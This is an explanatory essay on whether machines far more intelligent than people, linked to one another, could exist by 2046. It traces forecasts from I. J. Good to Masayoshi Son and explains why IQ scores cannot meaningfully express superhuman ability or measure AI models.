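# Whether machines with intelligence far above human levels, connected to one another, are plausible within twenty years

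## The claim, its parts and its history

Superintelligence is the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. Some technologists and investors expect one soon, and some of them express the forecast in terms of IQ (intelligence quotient), a score that ranks a person's test performance against a sample of other people. Perhaps the best-known version comes from Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, who has spoken of machines with an IQ of 10,000. The general claim is that within about twenty years, by 2046, machines with IQs far above any person's will exist and be connected to others like them.

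### The parts of the claim

The claim has five parts: machines will have general ability, they will far surpass people, an IQ score can express by how much, they will work in connection with one another, and all of this will happen by 2046.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work, though definitions differ and Son alone has used at least two. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else lacks this general ability. AGI does not by definition include superintelligence, because a machine could have general ability and be only about as capable as a good professional. Connection is also separate from intelligence, since any data centre links thousands of machines of modest ability, and a single isolated machine might in principle outthink everybody. A machine could even surpass people in every respect without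 having a meaningful IQ score, if its ability were beyond the range of the scale. The claim would then need another measure of intelligence, but the rest of it would be unaffected.

The claim is true only if all its parts are, so it can be no more probable than its least probable part. If there were four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of being true, the whole claim would have about a 41% chance. The parts are not really independent, though. A machine that can do nearly all mental work can also do AI research, so reaching general ability makes it more likely that machines will go well beyond it.

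The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Quartz (2026) reported that by May 2026 Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Arguments about what comes next also use the terms compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems.

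### What "plausible" can mean

People who call the claim plausible may mean any of three things. The weakest is that it is *not ruled out*, because nothing in physics or computer science forbids it. A stronger meaning is that it is *likely enough to plan for*. How likely that is depends on the stakes. For example, a town may build a levee against a flood with a one-in-fifty chance of happening in any given year. The strongest meaning is that the claim is *more likely than not* to be true.

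Much of the disagreement over superintelligence comes from people treating evidence for one of these as if it settled another. Brains are physical objects, so machines might match them. This is a decent reason to think the claim is not ruled out, but it doesn't help predict the date. Likewise, a critic who shows that the odds are below one half has not shown that the possibility is safe to ignore.

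### Forecasts before Son

The statistician I. J. Good made an early forecast in 1965, which *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

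In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He thought engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, biologists might improve the human intellect, people might join themselves closely to their machines, or large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. This last possibility is an early form of the "connected" part of the claim.

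Vinge based his date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described how his prediction could fail. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1993 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s without producing a superhuman mind. He also drew a distinction that affects how to read "far above people". He called a mind like ours that only ran faster weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight.

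Vinge also shows why "optimist" is a poor word in this field, since someone can expect AI soon without expecting it to go well. He expected superhuman intelligence early and feared the outcome, up to and including human extinction. Son has also expected it early and for years mostly welcomed it as a partner for humanity, although in October 2026 he warned that it could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*. Researchers avoid this confusion by speaking of timelines, which are forecasts of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A timeline is short if the forecast is soon and long if it is late, regardless of whether the arrival would be good news.

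Four years after Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to quantify the hardware argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The paper defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could be one computer or an ensemble of networked computers. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A network therefore meets his definition only if it behaves as a single mind in almost every field.

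Bostrom made an upper and a lower estimate of the human brain's computing power. For the upper estimate, he multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gave roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. For the lower, he used a method from the roboticist Hans Moravec. It starts with the retina, whose work engineers know how to reproduce on a computer, and scales up the computing needed per neuron to the whole brain. This gave 10¹⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹², so computing power had to double about six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the upper. Bostrom estimated the dates from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two. Using a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, he put the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the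 upper between 2015 and 2024. He also offered what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscience would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them in software.

The lower hardware forecast came true on time. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Bostrom recorded in a postscript that it had passed Moravec's figure. He added that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Hardware that could match a brain, by that estimate, had not produced human-level AI. The software forecast was wrong. Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks by correcting their errors, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, and looked to brain science for something better, but engineers now use backpropagation to train the largest models.

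Bostrom had written that he would outline "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, and some readers evidently took this as a prediction. In 2008 he explained that he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033, but thought people should take the possibility seriously.

### Son's forecasts

Son, like Bostrom, began by comparing chips with brains, but his arithmetic was much simpler. In the thirty-year vision that SoftBank announced in 2010, he counted about 30 billion cells in the human cerebrum and treated each as a switch that is on or off, like a transistor. He used Moore's law to predict that a single chip would hold more than 30 billion transistors by 2018. He expected computing power to grow a million-fold in thirty years, which amounts to twenty doublings, one every eighteen months. In his outlook for the next 300 years, Son also described "brain computers" that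 would teach themselves without a programmer.

The IQ figure had appeared by November 2015, when slides from SoftBank (2015) showed the bell curve of human scores, with the average person at 100, Albert Einstein at 190 and Leonardo da Vinci at 205, and put artificial intelligence at 10,000. Leonardo's score was not a test result, since he died almost four centuries before anyone devised an intelligence test. Son told a large audience in Barcelona in February 2017 that he expected one computer chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within three decades, according to The Japan Times (2017). Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported a different figure from the same speech, an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, which would be 100,000.

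Futurism traced the prediction back to the count of transistors against neurons and objected that most estimates give the brain 86 billion neurons. This objection matters less than it seems, because at one doubling every eighteen months, chips make up a factor of three in a little over two years. The main weakness is the step from parts to intelligence, since nobody has a rule that turns a ratio of parts into a test score. Bostrom's range gives each neuron between a thousand and a million operations a second, so a neuron is a poor match for a single switch. Bostrom also noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people do but lack human-level language and abstract thought.

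Son's record as a forecaster is mixed. Reuters (2023) judged that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true and that those about the Internet of Things, the linking of everyday devices, had not. He also has a great deal of money riding on this one. SoftBank owns the chip designer Arm and holds shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, told shareholders that he wants the group to become the "No. 1 Platform Provider" for superintelligence. He does seem to believe it. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024 he said he thought he was born to bring superintelligence about, as AI News (2024) reported. Two years later he told the broadcaster CNBC that he used ChatGPT for two or three hours a day because it was already smarter than he was in most fields, according to 陳, in *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*. What he expects, and when, has changed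 considerably along the way:

| Son speaking in | Arrival | How far above people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | within 30 years | one chip with an IQ of 10,000 | The Japan Times |
| October 2023 | AGI within 10 years | 10 times the sum of all human intelligence | Reuters |
| October 2023 | superintelligence in 20 years | 10,000 times human intelligence | Reuters |
| June 2024 | AGI by 2030 | 1 to 10 times smarter than humans | AI News |
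| June 2024 | superintelligence by 2035 | 10,000 times smarter than humans | AI News |
| June 2026 | within two years | ahead of people in 70–80% of fields, and there perhaps 10 times the average person | 陳 |

Son's predicted date moved from about 2047 to about 2028 in nine years. In Riyadh in 2017 he said there was "no more debate, no more doubt" that machines would surpass the brain this century, according to IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000*. In Riyadh in 2024 he gave 2035 for superintelligence, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024). In June 2026 he told CNBC that he had deliberately kept the ten-year figure conservative and had privately expected four. He said he made the latest change because OpenAI's engineers had told him one of their models was designing a future one, which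 is the mechanism Good described in 1965.

Part of the movement, however, comes from less demanding definitions. In 2023 Son defined AGI as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. By 2024 he defined it as equal to a human genius, at most ten times as capable as one average person, which lowered the threshold by a factor of several billion. What he predicted in 2026 would arrive within two years looks much more like his 2024 description of AGI than his 2024 description of superintelligence, so the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 may be nearly the same forecast under different names. In his message to shareholders that same month, he added the condition that superintelligence should mean intelligence "guided by wisdom" and not cognitive ability alone.

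Son's predictions about connected machines grew over the same years. In 2010 he predicted that chips in shoes and glasses would be linked through the cloud, and in 2017 he described the superintelligence as a single chip. By June 2024, Quartz reported, he was describing AI models that would work together like the neurons of a brain. In July 2026 he forecast that by 2040 there would be 100 trillion agents deciding, acting and communicating with one another without human involvement, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. Neurons make up one mind, but 100 trillion agents that make their own decisions sound more like an economy, which would not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, however much it produced.

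Both forecasts use the number 10,000, but the earlier one predicts an IQ of 10,000 and the later one an intelligence 10,000 times the average. Neither is defined well enough to measure. An IQ score is a rank among people, so a score of 10,000 has no meaning, and "10,000 times smarter" could mean thinking 10,000 times faster, doing the work of 10,000 people, or solving problems that no number of people could. If IQ could be multiplied, the later forecast would be 100 times larger than the earlier one, since 10,000 times the average score of 100 is a million.

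## What an IQ score measures and where the scale ends

An IQ score is only a rank, and a ranking has a top. An IQ of 10,000 is therefore not a large amount of intelligence in the way that 10,000 horsepower is a large amount of power.

### How psychologists make a score

The best-known IQ test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Pearson published its fifth edition (WAIS-5) in 2024. An examiner gives one person seven subtests in about 45 minutes. The person defines words, explains what two things have in common, copies patterns with blocks, finds the missing piece of a design, balances pictured scales, puts strings of digits in order from memory, and copies symbols under a time limit. The points on each subtest add up to a raw score.

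A raw score means little until someone knows how other people do. Before publication, therefore, the publisher gives the test to a norm sample, a group chosen to resemble the population. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe the sample for the WAIS-5: 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, matched to the census on sex, ethnicity, education and region. There were 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The publisher works out what share of an age band each raw score beats, and finds the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that beats the same share. The distance of that point from the middle, counted in standard deviations, is *z*, and

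IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

Someone who does better than 84% of people of the same age is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115.

Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) uses a fictional 70-year-old woman as an example. Her 31 raw points for copying block patterns convert to a scaled score of 11. Scaled scores on each subtest have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a maximum of 19. Her seven scaled scores add up to 82, compared with an average of 70. That sum is higher than those of 77% of people her age, so her IQ is 111.

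The same report compares her with people aged 20 to 34. Against them, her 31 points give her a score of only 8, although her vocabulary score rises from 15 to 16. Her seven scores add up to 71, so the same answers would make her almost exactly average in this group.

The comparison group also goes out of date. For about a century, Americans gained roughly 3 IQ points a decade on old norms, a trend called the Flynn effect. Publishers kept resetting the average to 100, so a whole population could become much better at the test without its average IQ changing. When 186 people took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, Winter and colleagues found that the gain had slowed to 1.2 points a decade. The rate matters in American courts, which may not sentence a person with an intellectual disability to death and often adjust an old score before deciding.

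Early IQ scores were quotients. The German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 that testers divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman at Stanford University multiplied the result by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old therefore had an IQ of 150. The quotient made little sense for adults, because performance levels off with age and a "mental age of 60" would not indicate a gifted 40-year-old. It also produced too many very high scores. In the 1937 sample for Terman's test, about 1 person in 430 scored 150 or more, compared with about 1 in 2,330 expected under the modern definition. An IQ of 10,000 would be meaningless even as a quotient, because a ten-year-old would have to perform like the average thousand-year-old.

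### How rare a high score is

Because a modern score stands for a rank, each one corresponds to a degree of rarity, which follows from the normal curve:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |

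Each extra IQ point makes a score rarer by a larger factor than the point before it. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so ranking everyone alive would give the top person an IQ of about 195 and no one a higher score. SoftBank's slide gave Leonardo da Vinci an IQ of 205, which would make him 1 in about 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived.

An IQ of 10,000 is (10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660 standard deviations above the mean. If the normal curve held that far out, we would expect one person with that score in a population whose size is a number with about 94,600 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The *z*-score describes a person's place in a group, and no group exists in which anyone could be at *z* = 660.

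No one knows whether human ability follows a normal curve far from the average. Test publishers make their scores follow this curve by convention. The curve fits well enough in the middle, where there are plenty of people to check it against.

### Why tests stop near 160

The scales of real tests end well below 195. In an age band of 180 people, the top scorer would typically have an IQ of about 138, and the top scorer in the whole WAIS-5 sample of 2,020 people would typically have one of about 149. Publishers calculate scores above those levels by extending smooth curves past the data. The chart of IQ scores in Pearson's sample report stops at 160.

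A rough calculation gives nearly the same limit. The highest possible sum on the seven subtests is 7 × 19 = 133, which is 63 points above average. How rare that is depends on how strongly the subtests correlate. If the average correlation is 0.5, which also reproduces the invented woman's 111, the sum has a standard deviation of about 15.9, so 133 is about four standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 160. This is the test ceiling, the highest score the test can give. Two people who reach it get the same score, even if one of them could have solved much harder problems.

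Examiners normally stop a subtest after a run of wrong answers, but Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, the publisher's guide to the test, notes that gifted people often reach that point late or run out of questions first. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* reports the same problem in a group of mathematically gifted children, who averaged 16.6 out of 19 on the arithmetic subtest. Their scores bunched together near the maximum, which hid differences between them and probably made the subtest's correlations with other subtests look too weak.

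Pearson has tried to raise the ceiling of its children's test, the WISC-V. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm sample had scored 150 or more on any composite score, so Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, added 108 highly gifted children and produced new tables that run to 210. The new tables separated some children who had been tied, but the gifted group's average full-scale IQ rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, and its highest from 156 to 162. The tables therefore extend 48 points beyond the highest full-scale score in that group. Only about 1 person in 9 trillion would have an IQ of 210, so the table entry for it is based entirely on extrapolation.

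Measurement error is also larger for very high scores, commonly two to four times as large as it is near the average. Psychologists estimate the typical error in a score as 15 × √(1 − reliability), where reliability is the test's consistency and 1 would be perfect. The WAIS-5 has an average reliability of 0.97, according to Winter and colleagues, so its typical error is 2.6 points. This is why the invented woman's IQ of 111 has a 95% interval of 106 to 116.

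The extended tables show why. On the subtest about missing pieces of a design, a child who is nearly eleven and earns 28 points gets a scaled score of 19. A total of 29 points gives 21, 30 gives 23, 31 gives 25, and a perfect 32 gives 27. Each extra correct answer adds two thirds of a standard deviation, equivalent to 10 IQ points on that subtest, so one lucky guess or careless slip makes a large difference. High scores also tend to contain more good luck than bad, so the interval for the invented woman's verbal score of 124 runs from 115 to 130, further below the score than above it.

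Psychologists could write harder questions to help separate very able people, but that alone would not make an IQ of 190 meaningful. Such a score represents a one-in-a-billion performance, and they would have to test something like a billion people to find out what that performance is.

### Why 200 is not twice 100

Multiplying an IQ, as in Son's reported forecast of 1,000 times the human average, makes sense only on a ratio scale. Such a scale has a true zero and equal units, as the scales for length and weight do. A 2-metre plank is twice as long as a 1-metre plank, whether measured in metres or inches.

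IQ has no true zero. A score of 0 would be 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, which is a very low rank, not an absence of intelligence. The average is 100 only because psychologists chose that number, and the Wechsler tests use 10 for their subtests. Someone two standard deviations above the mean scores 130 on the IQ scale, which is 1.3 times the average, and 16 on the subtest scale, which is 1.6 times the average. Both scores describe the same rank, so neither ratio measures how much more intelligent the person is than average.

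Even adding IQ scores is doubtful, because nobody has shown that the gap in ability between 100 and 110 is the same size as the gap between 150 and 160. The cautious view is that the scores only rank people. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended IQ tests for most of his career, accepted that they lack the properties of a ratio scale. Raw scores do have a zero, but saying that one is double another is no more informative, because adding easy questions to the test would change the ratio.

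### The general factor and what it predicts

IQ is still meaningful for people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, explains this pattern. In the simplest version of his model, each test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to the test. A test's correlation with *g* is called its loading, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If every test has a loading of 0.71, every pair correlates at about 0.5, and *g* accounts for about half the variation in each test. Adding up several subtest scores partly cancels out the specific parts, so a full-scale IQ is a fairly good estimate of *g*.

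Most psychologists now place a layer of broad abilities between *g* and the individual tests. *The Internal Structure of the WISC-V in Chile* traces how the Wechsler children's tests moved from a split between verbal and performance ability to a hierarchy, with a general factor over four or five abilities such as verbal comprehension, working memory and processing speed. A person can be stronger in some of these than in others. The woman in Pearson's example scored 15 for vocabulary and 9 for putting digits in order, and both scores counted towards the same IQ.

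In people, *g* predicts performance at work and in training. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) combined 630 samples of workers and trainees who had taken the same American test battery. General ability predicted supervisors' ratings, production records, performance on sample tasks, instructors' ratings and course grades. The strength of the prediction varied with the measure and with the complexity of the job. The estimates were slightly lower than those from a well-known 1984 analysis.

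The size of the effect is disputed. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* recounts that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ and job performance. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that these figures were too low, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and partly because employers have results only for the people they hired, whose IQs vary less than applicants' do. Their corrections raised the figure to about 0.5. The paper objects that corrections can't make up for the small size and uneven quality of many of the original studies. Newer estimates that correct less for the difference between applicants and employees are closer to 0.3. IQ's correlation with school grades tends to be around 0.5, and its correlation with income around 0.2.

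A correlation of 0.5 means that IQ accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance, and one of 0.3 means 9%. Someone with an IQ of 130 would on average perform one standard deviation above the mean in the first case and 0.6 in the second. This is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Terman followed more than 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, and none of them won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whose scores were too low for his study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. These correlations all come from people within the ordinary range of scores, so they cannot support a prediction about performance at an IQ of 500.

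Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a cause or a summary. On the causal view, something in the brain, perhaps its speed or efficiency, affects performance on every mental task. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a common cause. If the mind contains many small processes and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half of their processes. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.5, as they would with a single factor and loadings of 0.71. In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops.

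Defenders of the causal view reply that large and quite different sets of tests rank people on *g* in almost the same order. But Thomson's account also predicts this, because two large sets of tests would draw on most of the same processes. Correlations among test scores alone probably cannot show which account is right.

The dispute affects how much of job performance researchers attribute to *g* and how much to narrower abilities. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* applies two methods to the same datasets. Incremental validity analysis attributes to *g* all the predictive power it shares with narrower abilities, then measures what those abilities add. Relative weights analysis divides the shared part between *g* and the narrower abilities. Attributing the shared part to *g* is reasonable if *g* causes the narrower abilities, but there is no obvious reason to do so if *g* only summarises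 them.

*g* describes how abilities vary together among humans. If Thomson is right, a machine with different component processes could be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and a single score would average out the difference. If *g* is instead a real property of human brains, a machine may have nothing equivalent to it. Either way, a high score on one kind of task is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

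### What "an IQ far above human levels" could mean

Someone who forecasts such a machine might mean only that it will get the top score on existing tests. This is coherent, but those tests stop at about 160, so the machine's score would mean only "160 or more". If the normal curve holds, about 260,000 living people would score that high.

The forecaster could also mean that the machine will outrank every living person on tests with enough hard questions. The IQ scale can just about express this, as "above 195". It cannot show how far ahead the machine is, because a machine slightly better than the best person and one vastly better would both rank first.

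Imagining a larger population would extend the scale a little way past 195, provided that the normal curve keeps its shape beyond the range anyone can check. An IQ of 205, for example, would mean the highest scorer among 780 billion people like us. But such a score would still describe only the extreme of human variation, which a machine's abilities need not resemble.

Son and others who use very large IQ figures seem to be describing how far machines will surpass people, rather than how machines would rank among them. To measure that gap, they would need a unit that does not come from ranking people. On the IQ scale, the strongest coherent forecast is that a machine will do better than the best person on every kind of mental test, with no figure for how much better.

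## What it means when an AI system takes an IQ test

The most quoted IQ scores for AI systems come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott. The top score there rose from 136 in April 2025 to 145 a year later.

Tracking AI uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles, each a pattern of shapes with a piece missing. The test taker has 25 minutes to choose the missing pieces from sets of options. Each right answer earns a point, with no penalty for wrong ones. Scores range only from 85 to 145, and Mensa warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

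Lott first showed the puzzles to chatbots as images, and they all failed. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, sometimes reasoned correctly from a picture it had misread. Lott therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. Lott's *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports that GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Claude 3 became the first model to score above 100. Each question adds about 3 IQ points at the low end, so Lott extended the scale downwards for weaker models. Random guessing gets about 6 of the 35 questions right, which is 63.5 on the extended scale.

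Scores then rose quickly. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 answered 25 questions correctly. Its successor, o3, reached an IQ score of 136 in April 2025. By April 2026, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro were tied at 145, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 141, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026).

The test's maximum score is 145, so the tie may hide a difference. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* nevertheless gives GPT-5.2 Pro 147, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives its successor 150. Mensa's test cannot produce either score, even as an average of several attempts. Presumably someone extended the scale upwards, as Lott had extended it downwards.

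### IQs estimated from benchmarks

AI IQ, a site that the engineer and investor Ryan Shea launched in May 2026, gives no model an IQ test. It estimates an IQ from results on twelve benchmarks, by a method that VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes. Shea sorted the benchmarks into four groups: abstract reasoning (two sets of grid puzzles called ARC-AGI), mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. For each benchmark he drew a curve by hand that converts a raw score into an IQ. The curves have lower maximums for benchmarks that are easy or likely to have leaked into training data. The site then takes a plain average of the four groups:

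IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ mathematics + IQ programming + IQ academic).

A model needs results in at least two groups to get an estimate, and the site lowers the estimate where results are missing. In mid-May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with about 132. GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, had about 75.

The main weakness is the curves that convert benchmark scores to IQ. A real IQ test bases its conversion on a norm sample of people, while Shea bases his on his own judgement of how hard each benchmark is. The site shows the shape of each curve but not the exact formulas or the data behind them. Someone else could reasonably draw steeper or flatter curves, which would make the rise of 60 points in 30 months larger or smaller.

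Psychologists also don't calculate overall IQ by averaging scores from different areas. Someone who scores 136 in four areas is rarer than someone who scores 136 in one, so a test publisher would give that person an overall IQ above 136. If the four areas correlated at 0.5, an average of 136 would correspond to an overall IQ of about 146.

Other critics object to using a single number at all because AI abilities are "jagged", meaning that a model may do graduate physics and fail at something a child can do. Human abilities are uneven too, but a person's overall IQ is still a fair guide to their scores on the separate parts of the test. We would need evidence to know whether the same is true of a machine.

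### Leaked questions, worded puzzles and repeated attempts

Mensa Norway's puzzles are public, so a model may have trained on them and be recalling answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. When o1 did well, Lott wrote others and kept them offline. The model still led its rivals on the new puzzles, so memory alone did not explain its lead.

Memorization may explain part of the high scores, though. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored only 116 on the unpublished puzzles, 20 points lower. A score of 136 beats about 99% of people, and 116 beats about 86%. AIgazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* reports a smaller gap for that later model, which scored 136 on the public test and 126 on the unpublished one. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The gap is also an unreliable measure of memorization,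 because CryptoSlate describes the unpublished set as harder. To separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty, Lott would need a large group of people to take both sets.

Putting the puzzles into words also makes them easier, because whoever describes a puzzle has to decide which features matter, and noticing those features is part of what people taking the test have to do. In June 2025 o3 scored 135 from the descriptions, the highest of the 24 models ranked in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). From the images it scored only 86, according to *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025). The top ten models in the ranking all worked from text, and the two lowest, which worked from images, scored 63 and 60, about the score expected from random guessing. This objection now applies much less to the best models, because the version of GPT-5.4 Pro that scored 145 reads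 images.

Tracking AI reports the average of a model's last seven runs, according to TAO Daily. Averaging reduces the effect of luck without raising the expected score. A random guesser's score would typically vary by 6 or 7 IQ points between attempts, but an average of seven attempts would vary by only about 2.5. Reporting the best of seven would be unfair, since it would add about 9 points to the guesser's score. Headlines about the top model among dozens have a milder form of this bias, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

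### Measurement invariance

Even if a model scored 145 on a single attempt at a brand-new test, working from the images, it might not have the same ability as a person with that score. Comparing the two requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same trait in the same way in models and in people.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the condition with a standard model of a test question:

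X = α + λξ + ε.

Here X is the score on the question and ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure. The constant α reflects how easy the question is, λ is the loading (how strongly the answer depends on the trait), and ε is noise. A test is invariant if people and machines with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers. If α or λ differs between people and machines, equal scores do not imply equal amounts of the trait. The trait might not even exist in one of the two groups.

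In April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest possible score on Mensa's visual patterns, and in May its successor, GPT-5.5, had the highest estimate on AI IQ. Yet GPT-5.5 failed half the time on ClockBench, a benchmark for reading analogue clocks, according to a commentator quoted by VentureBeat. Almost anyone who can solve the hardest pattern puzzles can read a clock, and test publishers have no reason to check this in adults because nearly everyone would get the question right. A person's high score therefore implies many abilities that the test never measured directly, but a machine with the same score may lack them. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test* describes how a psychologist found the same mismatch in an early version of ChatGPT, which had a very high verbal IQ but failed simple questions.

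Trouble perceiving the image could explain the failure in the clock example, so it does not prove that pattern puzzles measure something different in models. Researchers can test for invariance more directly by estimating the loadings separately for people and for models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) did this with a personality questionnaire and found substantially different loadings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises further failures. Models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into five traits as human answers do. Despite this, the usual statistic for a test's consistency sometimes looked acceptable.

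These results apply only partly to IQ tests, because puzzles have right answers and a habit of agreeing with everything would not raise a score. But the studies show that a model can get a normal-looking score on a human test without the structure that underlies the score in people. Anyone who says that a model has an IQ of 145 in the human sense needs evidence that the model has that structure.

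Invariance can also fail between two AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average considerably by giving it extra legal training, but few people would call the result an increase in general intelligence.

### A short program with an average IQ

The argument that IQ tests do not suit machines predates chatbots. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged the builders of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, to have it take a specially made set of intelligence tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a far simpler program had taken IQ tests years earlier, and that its success was more informative about the tests than about the program.

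*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. The program looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. For number sequences, it tried a few standard rules, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, or each number being the sum of the previous two. For questions about completing words, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It could not attempt picture questions and several other types, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing on those. They also reformatted most of the questions by hand. On twelve tests, the program scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96, and it scored above 100 on eight.

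Nobody would call this program about as intelligent as an average person. Psychologists could choose questions that it fails, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this would turn the IQ test into a CAPTCHA, the kind of distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, so its designers have to replace it when machines improve, and it doesn't measure anyone's intelligence.

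Their deeper objection is that machines have no norm population. Psychologists call a question hard if few people get it right, but no natural group of machines exists for a similar count. A programmer can even write a program that fails the questions people find easy and answers the ones they find hard. Loadings on *g*, the general factor in human test scores, don't transfer to machines either. A short program can complete a series, a task with a high loading in people. Most programs in 2012 couldn't read distorted letters, which people do with hardly any thought.

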